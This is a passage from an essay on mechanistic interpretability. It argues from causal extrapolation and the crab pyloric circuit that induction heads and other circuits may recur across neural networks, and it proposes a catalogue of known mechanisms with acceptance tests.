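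Khosrowi (2019), in *Extrapolation of causal effects*, explains why a partial comparison can be enough. If a cause can act only through one late stage, and a change in the cause reaches that stage in the new system, then differences earlier in the chain have not blocked it. An induction head's attention is such a stage. If the head reliably attends to the right token in repeated random text, the information it needs has reached it, and a researcher can conclude this without finding the previous-token head. The inference is weaker if the network has backup heads or another route, because the cause can then act without passing through that stage.

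Khosrowi also identifies a case where the method fails. The aflatoxin researchers were explaining cancers that had already occurred in people who had been exposed. Policymakers usually want to predict what will happen when they try something new. Suppose free bed nets reduced malaria in one region because people hung them over their beds. In a region that has never received nets, no data can show whether people will hang them up or fish with them, and handing out nets to find out would make the extrapolation unnecessary.

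The two situations correspond to two kinds of unexamined network. A network that has been trained but not analysed can be tested in any way, so the circle is mainly a question of how much work the tests take. Comparing a few informative stages is worthwhile if it takes less work than analysing the whole network. A network that nobody has trained is like the region without nets, since it has no activations to compare.

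Khosrowi suggests examining parts of the mechanism separately, for instance by testing the insecticide on mosquitoes from the new region. The nearest equivalent for an untrained network is to train small versions with the planned architecture and data. These small models can show whether a new design still forms induction heads, but using them to predict the full-sized model requires another extrapolation from small to large. The four sizes of Pythia give some support for that extrapolation for previous-token heads.

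### Similar rhythms from different settings

The pyloric network, a small circuit in the crab's nervous system, is a hard case for anyone who relies on recurrence. It produces a rhythm in the animal's stomach, and its three main types of neuron fire bursts in a fixed order. Astrid Prinz, Dirk Bucher and Eve Marder showed in 2004 that this circuit can produce similar activity with very different conductances, which determine how easily current flows through each neuron's membrane and how strongly one neuron affects another. *Training deep neural density estimators to identify mechanistic models of neural dynamics* builds on their result with a model of the circuit that has 31 such parameters.

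Circuits that behave similarly can have very different parameters. *When can neuronal activity-dependent homeostatic plasticity maintain circuit-level properties?* describes a set of simplified model circuits that all produced the rhythm in the same order and with similar timing. Seven of the 15 parameters still varied over more than 94% of their allowed range.

Someone who recorded only the circuits' normal rhythm would correctly find perfect recurrence but miss differences in the underlying parameters. *Mapping circuit dynamics during function and dysfunction* calls this variation "cryptic", because a circuit has many more parameters than its output has ways to vary. Disturbing the circuits can expose the differences. For instance, injecting current into a neuron can shift the timing of the rhythm by an amount that depends on the connections. Two circuits that have behaved identically under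 every condition tried may therefore respond differently to a new one.

The same could be true of an attention head that has the same attention pattern in nine seeds. Counting more seeds under the same conditions would not reveal the difference, but disturbing the networks might. Some parameters of the crab's circuit matter more than others. *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic conductances* reports that, in the three-cell model, the connections between cells can vary more than the properties of the cells themselves without disrupting the rhythm. If researchers could learn which properties of a neural network circuit are sensitive, they would know which ones to measure in each new network.

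### A catalogue with an acceptance test

Recurring mechanisms could serve a more modest purpose than standard components. A catalogue would list known mechanisms, and researchers would check each new network for the relevant ones before relying on them. Each entry would describe what the mechanism does, where it usually forms, which networks have had it, why it is thought to recur, and how to test for it. For induction heads, the test could use repeated sequences of random tokens, as Olsson and colleagues did.

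A positive test for a mechanism in a new network is more conclusive if the mechanism has recurred in earlier ones. Suppose a test detects a mechanism in 90% of the networks that have it and gives a false alarm in 5% of those that don't. If earlier networks suggest a 90% chance that a new one has the mechanism, a positive result raises this to 99%. For a rare mechanism with a 10% chance, the same result raises it only to 67%. After a negative result, the common mechanism still has about a 49% chance of being present, so the researcher should look again before concluding that it is missing.

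Before a network is trained, the catalogue supports only general expectations about it. A developer planning another transformer with many layers, trained on ordinary text, can expect induction heads and late suppression neurons, and can prepare tests and monitoring tools for them. These expectations become less reliable as the planned changes to the data, architecture or training method get larger. The suspected cause in each entry indicates which changes could prevent that feature or circuit from recurring.

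Before deployment, researchers can test the trained network instead of relying on expectation. They can find the particular heads, measure how strong they are and remove them to see what changes. The result applies to that network only until somebody trains it further. Steel warns about interventions that change the system they were meant to improve, and Trott retells one of his examples. An irrigation project let a Malaysian village grow two rice crops a year, which at first helped nearly everyone. But the faster harvests led landowners to rent machines instead of hiring labourers, and poorer villagers lost wages. Fine-tuning a model to strengthen a useful circuit could likewise alter the parts that made the circuit useful, so researchers would have to repeat the test.

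Passing a test on ordinary text is weak evidence of how a network will handle unusual text, just as the crab's normal rhythm is weak evidence of how it will respond to injected current. A catalogue entry helps most with untested situations when it explains the mechanism well enough to predict where it will fail. For the bracket circuit that Gao and colleagues traced, a good acceptance test would include a long nested list, which the circuit should mistake for a flat one. If the new network makes this mistake, it probably uses the catalogued mechanism, and its other predicted limits become more credible.

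In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) recommend collecting behavioural "signatures" of an algorithm, such as patterns of breakdown, because they can help identify the mechanism inside a network. *Charting and navigating the space of solutions for recurrent neural networks* (2021) reports that networks trained with identical settings fell into a handful of qualitatively different classes, and that a network's activity on familiar inputs partly predicted its class. If the classes also fail in different ways, researchers could use that activity to narrow down a network's likely failures before seeing any.

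A catalogue contains only mechanisms that somebody has already found. A new network could pass every test in it and still have a mechanism that no earlier network had, perhaps one that responds only to inputs the tests leave out. A low bound on exceptions for the known mechanisms therefore can't be used to estimate how many unknown ones there are.

### If machines can analyse every network

Trott gives two reasons the catalogue could still be useful even if automated tools could find the circuits in any network quickly and easily, so that nobody needed to guess from earlier models. First, a theory of which networks share mechanisms is partly an account of what makes two networks similar, so it would be worth having for its own sake and as a sign that the field was making progress. Second, full automation would produce descriptions of a huge number of individual networks, and researchers would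 need a common vocabulary to compare them.

Both replies are reasonable, but they appeal more to a scientist than to an engineer who wants to know whether one particular model is safe to use. The engineer has other reasons to care about universality. No tool can analyse a network before it exists, so decisions about what to train still depend on extrapolation. Researchers also need to validate the tool, which they can do only on networks whose mechanisms they already know. Trusting its output on a new network means assuming that the new network resembles those in the relevant ways. Automation would therefore still require premise 4, but applied to the tool instead of the mechanisms.

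Automation would at least let researchers examine hundreds of networks instead of nine, but they would still need that many networks to study, and Trott calls for more open models trained under controlled conditions. Trott hopes the field will eventually have a "phylogeny" of models, a family tree for predicting which pairs share which mechanisms and in what respects. Researchers could test such a tree by using it to predict a new model's mechanisms and recording the predictions before anyone examines the model's internals.
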